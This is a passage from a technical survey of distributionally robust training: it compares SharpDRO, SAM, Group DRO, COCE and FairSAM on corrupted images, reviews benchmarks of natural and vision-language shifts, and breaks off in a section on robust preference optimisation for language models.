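|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.9 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 85.8 |
| SAM | 93.2 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 85.5 |
| SharpDRO | 92.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 89.1 |

At severity 5, SAM and Group DRO were each less accurate than ERM, but their combination was 5.9 points more accurate than ERM. SAM was the best method on clean images and the worst from severity 3 upwards. Huang and colleagues suggest that the common images dominate the sharpness of the whole training set, so SAM flattens the loss for them but not for the rare ones.

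SharpDRO lost almost no accuracy on the common images. If the test images had the same mix of severities as the training images, its overall accuracy would be about 91.5%, compared with 90.3% for SAM and 89.0% for both ERM and Group DRO. This is unusual for a method that concentrates on the worst group, and a likely reason, discussed below, lies in the published code.

The next table gives accuracy at severity 5 for every dataset and corruption. The first three methods are directly comparable, but JTT and the second version of SharpDRO had no severity labels.

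| Dataset and corruption | ERM | Group DRO | SharpDRO | JTT | SharpDRO, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 78.8 | 78.2 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 81.4 | 82.1 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 82.6 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 78.8 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 50.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
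| CIFAR-100, JPEG | 50.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 | 51.9 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, snow | 57.3 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100, shot noise | 47.3 | 49.3 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet-30, Gaussian noise | 65.3 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-30, JPEG | 78.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-30, snow | 75.6 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| ImageNet-30, shot noise | 64.6 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

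SharpDRO with labels beat ERM and Group DRO in all 12 comparisons, with an average lead over ERM of 3.7 points. Its best case was Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-30 with Gaussian noise, it led Group DRO by only 2.4 points. The gains don't always increase with severity, although Huang and colleagues say they do. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, SharpDRO's lead over ERM fell from 8.0 points at severity 2 to 3.6 at severity 5.

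The version without labels did nearly as well, averaging 71.0% across the 12 comparisons against 71.2% for the version with labels, and it scored higher in five. Either the confidence score detects noisy images very well, or choosing the right group contributes little to SharpDRO's success.

### The radius and the running time

Huang and colleagues also varied the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 2. A larger radius improved accuracy on severely corrupted images but reduced it on mildly corrupted ones. They suggest that the rare, severely corrupted images benefit from exploring a wider neighbourhood of weights, whereas a large perturbation moves the network too far from the weights that suit the common, mildly corrupted ones. An engineer therefore has to decide which images matter most before choosing a radius, and needs some labelled noisy images to check the choice.

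SharpDRO's running time was nearly the same as SAM's on all three datasets, or about twice that of ERM.

### Gaps in the evidence

The main tables compare SharpDRO with ERM, Group DRO and two methods that look for patterns that hold at every severity, IRM and REx. REx came second on the noisiest CIFAR-10 images, with 80.5%. The tables don't include adversarial training or data augmentation. Augmentation is an obvious alternative because the experimenters created the noise with a short program, which could also add severe noise to all 40,000 training images instead of 120. Holland and Hamada note that augmentation works very well when simple functions can recreate the corruption. SharpDRO would be more useful for damage that nobody can simulate, but the experiments don't include any.

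Group DRO was probably at a disadvantage too. It needs very strong weight decay or early stopping to work reliably in large networks, but Huang and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.0005 and trained for 200 passes through the training data. SharpDRO's lead might be smaller against a well-regularised Group DRO.

It is also hard to tell how much the results vary by chance. The tables give accuracy in per cent with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.06, but their unit is unclear. If the standard deviations are in percentage points, separately trained networks had almost identical accuracy, which would be very surprising. If they are fractions, 0.02 means two percentage points, and some of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

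The paper also does not give the number of test images at each severity. Holland and Hamada say that the training and test severities follow the same distribution. If so, only about 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have severity 5, and SharpDRO's 5.9-point lead over ERM would amount to about two images per run. The consistent direction of the results across 12 comparisons would then be better evidence than the size of any one gain.

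### What the published code computes

Holland and Hamada went through the public code and found that each update adds two gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,(\hat g+\tilde g), \qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \tilde g=\sum_s q_s\nabla L_s\!\left(\theta+\rho\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\right)$$

The first, $\hat g$, is the ordinary average gradient that ERM uses. The second, $\tilde g$, is a Group DRO gradient with weights $q_s$, computed after a SAM displacement. The stated objective contains only the worst group's loss at the displaced weights, so $\hat g$ should not be there. The code also displaces the weights uphill on the average loss of all the images, whereas the objective calls for moving uphill on the worst group's loss. Huang and colleagues mention in their appendix that they add $\hat g$ back, but they don't revise the objective to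 match.

The difference is large in practice. Take a batch of 100 images with one image of severity 5 and at least one of every other severity. At the start of training, the six groups have equal weights, so that single image contributes a sixth of $\tilde g$ and a hundredth of $\hat g$, or about 9% of the total weight. Under ERM it would have 1%. Under the stated objective, it would have all of it if severity 5 were the worst group. (Only about one batch in four contains such an image in the first place.)

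Even if the group weights later shift entirely to severity 5, half of the total weight still goes to the ordinary mix of images, so the code in effect trains for both average and worst-case performance. This probably explains why SharpDRO did so well on clean images.

The extra average gradient also makes the comparison with SAM and Group DRO harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues present these methods as SharpDRO with one component removed, but neither includes that gradient. Adding a second gradient can make each step about twice as long at the same learning rate. Isolating the effect of sharpness would require running the same code without the displacement, so that the update is the sum of an ERM gradient and a Group DRO gradient. If that did as well as SharpDRO, the gains would not come from flatness.

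The public code does not include the version without severity labels, so Holland and Hamada could not check how it works.

### SharpDRO with a small network

Holland and Hamada reran SharpDRO on all three datasets with Gaussian noise, using three runs per setting. With the original Wide ResNet, SharpDRO still had clearly higher balanced accuracy than ERM. Changing how often each severity occurred in the data made little difference, whether they made all six severities equally common or reversed the Poisson distribution so that most images were very noisy.

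The results changed greatly when a small network with two convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers replaced the Wide ResNet. With Poisson severities, SharpDRO's balanced accuracy fell well below ERM's on all three datasets, even though SharpDRO was given the severity labels and ERM was not.

Holland and Hamada's explanation is that a small network performs poorly on many images, including clean ones. The losses at different severities then overlap heavily, so the group with the highest loss in a batch may be worst by chance. They also found a large gap between SharpDRO's training and test losses, which suggests that it gave too much weight to images that were too damaged or odd for the network to learn anything general from them.

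The choice of measure may account for some of the fall. SharpDRO is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group, whereas balanced accuracy is an average over all the groups. A network that scores 60% at five severities and 50% at the sixth has a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. One that scores 54% at every severity has a lower balanced accuracy but does better on its worst group. A large network can often improve on one group without losing accuracy on another, but a small one may not be able to.

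The theory of reweighting suggests that poorly chosen group weights can do real harm when a network can't fit every example. SharpDRO therefore looks risky for an engineer who needs a compact network for a car or a camera.

### COCE, an alternative with one gradient

Holland and Hamada propose concentrated OCE (COCE), which needs neither severity labels nor a second gradient. OCE stands for "optimized certainty equivalent", a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Like CVaR, COCE emphasises hard images, but it also pushes the losses towards a fixed target $c$, so that they end up close together. If the losses on individual images are all similar, the average losses at different severities will be similar too.

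In the version they tested, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(\tau+2\max(\ell_i-\tau,0)-c\big), \qquad h(u)=\sqrt{u^2+1}-1$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss. The program can compute the median directly or learn $\tau$ along with the network's weights, and they tried both. The inner expression raises every loss below the median to $\tau$ and doubles the distance of every other loss from it. The function $h$ then penalises the distance from the target. It grows like a square for small distances and like a straight line for large ones, so a single extreme loss can't dominate training.

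For four images with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1, a threshold $\tau$ of 0.3 and a target of 0.4, the transformed losses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 3.9. If $\tau$ is held fixed, the first two images have no effect on the update. COCE gives the third image's gradient a weight of 0.57 and the fourth's a weight of 1.92, whereas CVaR would give both a weight of 2. COCE therefore concentrates more on the hardest image than CVaR does, but no image can have a weight above 2.

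Later in training, most losses fall below the target. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and an image has a loss of 0.05, its transformed loss is 0.09. This is below the target of 0.4, so the update raises the loss on that image instead of lowering it. The name "soft ascent-descent" refers to this change of direction. Raising these low losses keeps the training loss from going to zero, which may help reweighting keep its effect in a large network.

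The change of direction also connects COCE to SAM. Suppose that one update moves uphill on a transformed loss $L$ and pushes the loss past the target, and that the next moves downhill on the transformed loss $L'$ of another image. With suitably scaled steps of size $a$, the two updates together give

$$\theta_{t+2}=\theta_t-a\left[\nabla L'\big(\theta_t+a\nabla L(\theta_t)\big)-\nabla L(\theta_t)\right]$$

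The first gradient in the brackets is computed after an uphill step, much as in SAM. When the two images are the same, the combined update approximately reduces the squared length of the gradient, which tends to lead to flatter regions. But this result requires a special step size for each image and a loss that crosses the target at exactly the right moment. The experiments instead used batches of 100 images and an ordinary learning-rate schedule, so the proof only suggests that COCE might reduce sharpness.

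With the Wide ResNet and Poisson severities, COCE was better than ERM and competitive with SharpDRO in balanced accuracy. That is a good result for a method that uses no severity labels and computes half as many gradients. Varying the target between 0.0125 and 0.4 made little difference. With the small network, both COCE and SharpDRO fell below ERM, though COCE did so by much less.

### Clean training and corrupted testing

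Holland and Hamada also trained the Wide ResNet on clean images only and tested it on images with Gaussian noise. Clean training images have no severity groups for SharpDRO to reweight, so they compared COCE with SAM.

COCE's balanced accuracy was at least as good as ERM's on all three datasets and matched SAM's on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-30, its average loss on the corrupted test images was close to SAM's. COCE needs only one gradient per update, so it could replace SAM with less computation, although the results don't show that it is more accurate.

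COCE has had little testing. Holland and Hamada tried only one corruption and one threshold, the median, and say their investigation is still at an early stage. They expect the choice of threshold to have a strong effect, but they don't yet have a method for choosing it together with the target. They did not compare COCE with JTT, DORO or data augmentation, which also don't need severity labels.

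### FairSAM and unequal drops in accuracy

Image corruption can reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAM to this problem. Like Holland and Hamada's last experiment, it trains on clean images and tests on corrupted ones, but the groups are demographic. Its main measure of disparity is the difference between two groups' drops in accuracy when images are corrupted. If one group loses 2 points and the other loses 10, the disparity is 8.

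FairSAM gives each group the same total weight, regardless of its size. Within a group, images with larger gradients and greater sharpness get more weight. FairSAM then computes a single SAM displacement from the weighted loss of the batch. The table compares ResNet-18 networks by their accuracy on corrupted images, in per cent, and gives the disparity in percentage points in brackets.

| Task, with groups compared | Corruption | Ordinary training | Group DRO | SAM | FairSAM |
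|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, by gender | Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 88.3 (10.8) | 90.8 (2.0) | 91.1 (4.1) | 92.9 (0.7) |
| Big nose, by age | Snow, severity 3 | 79.0 (7.5) | 76.5 (4.4) | 79.8 (5.8) | 78.9 (1.0) |
| Gender, by age | Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 59.6 (3.0) | 51.3 (14.5) | 68.9 (2.1) | 68.9 (0.7) |

FairSAM had the smallest disparity on every task. On the third task, SAM's reported overall accuracy, which equals FairSAM's, is probably a misprint. SAM scored 62.1% on one age group and 70.5% on the other, and the group sizes imply an overall accuracy of about 65.9%, which would put FairSAM about three points ahead.

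A smaller disparity isn't always an improvement for everyone. On the big-nose task, FairSAM reduced the disparity by 4.8 points compared with SAM, but about two-thirds of that reduction came from the higher-accuracy group losing 4.0 points instead of 0.9. The other group's accuracy on snowy images rose from 63.8% to 69.8%. Accuracy over both groups was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

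The results are also noisier than they first appear. Dai and colleagues omit standard deviations from their main tables because they are usually below 0.1%, but in a separate test of the radius on the third task, accuracy on corrupted images at the default radius of 0.05 had standard deviations of 0.5 points for one group and 1.1 for the other. Raising the radius to 0.1 lowered this accuracy in both groups, so Dai and colleagues did not see the benefit of a larger radius that Huang and colleagues saw at high severities.

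Plain SAM improved accuracy on corrupted images in all three of these comparisons, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments it did worse than ERM at severities 3 to 5. The training data may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' training set contained a few very noisy images, and SAM makes individual unusual examples harder to memorise, so it may have learned less from those images than ERM did. The FairSAM experiments used clean training images, so this disadvantage could not arise.

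## Tests on shifts the training did not anticipate

Huang and colleagues trained and tested each SharpDRO network on the same type of corruption. But a car prepared for fog will also encounter glare and dust, so it matters whether protection against one shift carries over to others. Large comparisons since 2020 suggest that it often doesn't. Group DRO scored higher than ordinary training (ERM) on only one of ten datasets of real-world shifts.

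### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some measure meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. Some test shifts were synthetic, made by a program that corrupted or attacked the images. Seven were natural, with unaltered pictures from new sources. For example, ImageNetV2 repeats the way the original ImageNet test set was collected, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two sets of video frames test whether a classifier stays correct on neighbouring frames that look much the same to people.

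Networks that are more accurate on the standard test images also tend to be more accurate on shifted ones. Among the networks with ordinary training, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A method can therefore raise accuracy on shifted images just by raising accuracy everywhere. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

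$$R_{\text{eff}}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. It comes from a straight line through the ordinary models' results, on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%.

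Suppose that ordinary networks with a standard accuracy of 80% usually reach 68% on the shifted images, and that those with 90% usually reach 80%. A network that scores 80% on the standard images and 75% on the shifted ones then has an effective robustness of 7 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, although it gets slightly more of the shifted images right.

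This example suggests that high effective robustness is not enough to make a method useful. On the video frames, ResNet-50 networks with AT had an average effective robustness of about 4 points. But their accuracy on the hardest neighbouring frames was 8.5 points lower than that of the same network without AT on one video set, and 0.7 points lower on the other. AT had reduced standard accuracy so much that these networks were still less accurate on the hardest frames, despite a smaller drop. Taori and colleagues call this direct comparison relative robustness, and they want a method to improve both measures. The earlier results on tuning suggest that AT with a smaller perturbation radius might have reduced accuracy less.

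### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues also trained several ResNet-50 networks on one or a few of the ImageNet-C corruptions. With some exceptions, each network became robust only to the corruptions it was trained on. Rusak and colleagues, however, found that training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on the other types of corruption by about five percentage points. Training on one corruption can therefore improve robustness to others, but it doesn't do so reliably.

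Robustness to corruptions was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Across the networks with robust training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with that on ObjectNet. For resistance to attacks, the correlations were −0.05 for ImageNetV2 and −0.26 for ObjectNet.

The correlation with corruption robustness was higher on still frames from the two video sets, at 0.61 and 0.52. Video often contains blur and compression damage, which may explain the difference. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on one of these sets by 6.3 points, but such gains were not consistent across other natural shifts.

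Robust training did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One network that combined AT with a component for removing noise from its features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Robust training can therefore help with a shift it was not designed for, but results on the other natural test sets show that this is unusual.

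The comparison included no DRO models, because Taori and colleagues knew of none pretrained on ImageNet.

### Group DRO on new cameras and hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared Group DRO with ERM on ten datasets of shifts that arise in practice. Sagawa had also led the work that brought Group DRO to large neural networks, so the comparison was unlikely to be biased against the method.

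One dataset contains about 203,000 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 wildlife cameras. The training and test photographs come from different cameras, which vary in lighting, angle and background. The score, macro F1, accounts for missed animals and false alarms in each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Another dataset contains tissue images from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training images, where the tissue staining may look different.

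The table compares these two datasets with CivilComments. For CivilComments, the score without the shift is the average accuracy over all comments, and the other two scores are the accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM, without the shift | ERM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
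| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO was clearly worse than ERM on the wildlife camera dataset. The difference on the hospital dataset was well within the variation between runs. Group DRO also scored below ERM on the other seven datasets, though sometimes only slightly.

The uncertainty set explains much of this pattern. In the wildlife experiment, it contained every mixture of the training cameras, but a new camera with a different background is not a mixture of old ones. Group DRO also concentrates on the training camera with the highest loss. If the loss is high only because that camera's photographs are dark or blurred, giving them more weight may do little to help the network in other places. Group DRO was designed for cases like CivilComments, where every identity in the test comments also appears in the training comments.

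Even on CivilComments, the Group DRO objective may not account for all of the improvement. Two other methods reached about 66%, and Koh and colleagues attribute those methods' gains to sampling the rare group more often. This fits the earlier finding that simple balancing can perform nearly as well as Group DRO.

Real-world shifts do not always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy and left out several on which it didn't, including one of driving scenes from different locations. The results therefore show how Group DRO performs on difficult shifts, but are little help in estimating how common such shifts are.

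### When the same record has a different answer

Fog changes only the inputs. In tables of records, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer often changes too. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this a Y|X-shift in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), and they built a test collection, WhyShift, to study it. They examined 169 pairs of training and test populations, such as two US states, in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In at least 80% of the pairs, most of the loss came from a Y|X-shift.

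Suppose 60% of Californians with a certain education, occupation and working week earn more than \$50,000, but only 30% of people with the same record in Puerto Rico do. The best prediction is then "yes" in California and "no" in Puerto Rico, so a model given only these three features can't make the best prediction in both places. Giving some Californian records more weight doesn't help much, because it provides no information about which answers will be different in Puerto Rico.

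Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods on seven shifts, with 200 settings per method for each shift. Five were DRO methods: CVaR, chi-squared DRO, the outlier-resistant (DORO) versions of both, and Group DRO. The DRO methods were competitive on three of the shifts, including one from taxi rides in New York to those in Bogotá, but did worse on the other four. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the settings. Choosing the settings with data from the test population helped DRO considerably, but an engineer who has such data already knows something about the shift.

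Some of DRO's deficit in this comparison may come from the type of model. The DRO methods trained neural networks, while many of the strongest competitors were ensembles of decision trees, which often fit tabular data better. The tree ensembles were more accurate on the new populations, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods did when moved from the original population to the new ones.

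Adding a column to the data worked better in one case. A tree ensemble trained on Californian incomes lost 10.3 points of accuracy when applied to Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between records and incomes changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They suspected that language mattered in these jobs, so they added a column for English proficiency, and the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The same column made no significant difference for South Dakota. They also needed records from Puerto Rico to identify the column, so they were correcting for a shift that had already happened.

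The same four researchers later expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods. In its August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings had more effect than the uncertainty set or its radius. This confirms the earlier result on a larger scale but isn't an independent replication.

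### Images that defeat current vision-language models

None of these studies covers the models that now answer questions about images. VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, tests such models with 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models from four families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters.

Strong upsampling and elastic warping did more damage than the usual noise or weather. Saxena and colleagues first measured how much the images helped by removing them, which lowered accuracy on the visual questions by an average of 46.7 points. Strong upsampling, which introduces errors as it resizes an image, eliminated about two-thirds of that benefit, and strong elastic warping eliminated about half. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest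 severity. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points.

A training set with plenty of fog and sensor noise could still contain none of these four alterations. Resizing is a particular concern because software often resizes images before a model receives them, so it can do damage even in perfect weather. Training on the most severe version of a corruption may not be enough. Glass blur did the most damage at its mildest setting and the least at its strongest, although this may partly reflect how Saxena and colleagues defined the three levels.

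Parameter count was a poor guide to robustness. Saxena and colleagues measured the share of settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. It was 3.8% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model, but 9.8% for an InternVL model about the size of the smallest Qwen. Strong shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for the Gemma model and by 5.1 points for the Qwen family. An engineer therefore can't assume that test results from one model family apply to another.

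The effect of corrupting images also depends on the questions. On a second benchmark with harder, more academic questions, removing the images lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points. Most corruptions did little damage there, partly because the answers depended less on the images.

### A model can pass the blur test and fail on wording

Models for phones and cars often have to be small or compressed. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at reduced precision to save memory, with a 500-million-parameter one. On 100 images that both had answered correctly, a moderate blur lowered the accuracy of each by three points. The larger model lost no accuracy at full precision, which suggests that compression made it more sensitive to blur, though a difference of three images in 100 is too small to be sure.

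The models differed much more when the question changed. Erol asked each model whether it was true that an object was *not* in the picture, using objects that the model had already identified correctly. On one dataset, the small model wrongly agreed every time and the larger one 14% of the time. An engineer who had tested only for blur would have judged the two equally reliable. The models differ in size, design and precision, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the failure. The small model may also have failed partly because it has difficulty following complicated questions.

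The larger model had a different weakness, overconfidence. On a set of 2,000 questions about images, its average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct, so a car or phone could not have used that confidence to determine when to request help.

### Reliability on slightly different questions

The leading models of late 2026 also fail when questions are changed slightly, though less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange the objects in a picture, but it requires the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

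The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%.

Much of this fall would be expected from small risks adding up across the four questions in a family. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the chance of four correct answers to the same question was 93.8% on average. If failures on the four questions were independent, the chance of passing a whole family would be $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, only slightly below the measured 80.5%. Failing one question was therefore only weakly linked to failing a close variant, and success on one version gives limited assurance about the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while all 18 together made only 11 errors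 in 324 answers to the other three questions.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its reliability rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual families. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that had changed. These errors resemble those that spurious correlations cause in Waterbirds.

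The exam is evidence that even the strongest models can have high average accuracy and still fail in ways that are hard to predict. It doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

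### Is varied training data a better remedy?

If robust objectives transfer so poorly, collecting more varied data might work better. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, extra data gave an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, more than the best adversarially trained network achieved. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theorem, because new examples can change the final model in cases where reweighting often can't.

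But the gains from data were usually small and uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the size of the standard training set, had no effective robustness. More of the same kind of data didn't help either. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Variety therefore probably matters more than quantity, although the benefit may appear only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

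Results for recent models are similar. Vision-language models learn from far more images than the ImageNet classifiers did, yet they still fail surprisingly often on upside-down images. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding flipped, warped and resized images to the training data. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, and it again requires somebody to anticipate the shift.

A robust objective can be the better choice when the engineer knows the shift and already has examples of it. Group DRO improved the worst-group score on CivilComments by 14 points without any new comments, and collecting enough new ones to get the same gain might have been expensive. For a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of damage, I expect varied data to help more, but none of these studies compared the two approaches at equal cost.

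## Robust training of language models against shifts in prompts and preferences

Developers refine language models using people's judgements about which responses are better. Those judgements come from particular people and concern particular requests, so they can leave gaps. A rare harmful shift here means an unfamiliar group of users, wording or subject for which the model answers poorly or fails to refuse requests as it was trained to. DRO and SAM both have versions for this stage of training. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and in the most striking safety results these methods contributed only a small part of the gain.

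### Preference training and the DPO loss

After a language model is pretrained, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while staying close to a fixed reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

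Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, set out the derivation. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the reference model was. The formula also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Training can therefore use the margin

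$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

and minimise the loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to a response, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1.

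At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The margin is then $0.1\times10=1$ and the loss is 0.31. But the loss is also 0.31 if the preferred response falls by 5 and the rejected one by 15. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely.

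Like ERM, DPO averages this loss over all the comparisons, so a few comparisons that involve harmful requests in an unusual dialect have very little effect on the average.

### Worst-case groups and worst-case comparisons

The most direct remedy is Group DRO with the DPO loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-Free RLHF*. The uncertainty set contains mixtures of known groups of users or prompts, and training reweights them as it does groups of images. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also that of an unrelated and better-known reinforcement learning method, described below.)

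Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a ball around the whole distribution of comparisons instead of using groups. They defined the ball by the Wasserstein distance in one version (WDPO) and the KL divergence in the other (KLDPO). The KL version can only reweight collected comparisons, while the Wasserstein version also covers altered ones.

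Both versions of DPO learn from a fixed set of responses. Sahu and Wells' method, DRO-REBEL, whose first version appeared in September 2025, can learn from new ones. It builds on REBEL, an algorithm in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The update then minimises

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}-(r_1-r_2)\right)^2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, $\eta$ is a step size and $\Delta$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds of the first response over the second. If the first response scores 2 points higher and $\eta$ is 0.5, the target for $\Delta$ is 1, so those odds should rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

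DRO-REBEL minimises the worst-case average of this squared error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball of distributions. The Wasserstein version penalises large gradients of the loss, and the KL version gives more weight to examples with high losses. The chi-squared version solves for a single extra number at each update. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on three benchmarks: one that tests emotional tone, one that uses mixtures of several reward scores, and one that uses conversations from a dataset not used in training.

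They also prove a bound on the squared error of robust DPO that shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a hundred times more data reduces them only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for the new bound. The proof covers a simplified model whose rewards are linear in fixed features, and it assumes that the data already cover every direction in which those features vary. A rare harmful shift is likely to violate that assumption. The reward model is another weak point, because its mistakes about unfamiliar requests can pass into the language model.

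### TPO and shifts at three levels

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (October 2026) argue that a change in users can simultaneously alter the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and the preferences people express about the same two responses. Their uncertainty set has a separate radius for each.

The group radius limits how much of the total weight can move from one group to another. With a radius of 0.1, a group that makes up 5% of the data can count for at most 15%. This makes TPO less extreme than ordinary Group DRO, which can give one group all the weight. The prompt radius defines a Wasserstein ball around the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent a prompt's words.

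The preference radius $\rho$ is the largest probability with which an imaginary adversary may reverse a rater's choice. Reversing a choice changes the loss from $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ to $\ln(1+e^{m})$, an increase of exactly $m$. The adversary therefore reverses choices only when the margin is positive, and the worst-case loss is

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m,0)$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, but this loss is lowest at $m=\ln((1-\rho)/\rho)$ for any $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5. At $\rho=0.05$ the best margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the rater's choice, and at $\rho=0.2$ it is 1.4, or 80%.

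Each training step first changes the prompt embeddings to increase the loss, then updates the group weights, and then updates the model. Jian and Yang tested the method on responses with different emotional tones, which they sorted automatically into six groups. At test time they changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the reward that determined the preferred response, or did all three. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters at telling preferred responses from rejected ones.

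| Training | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
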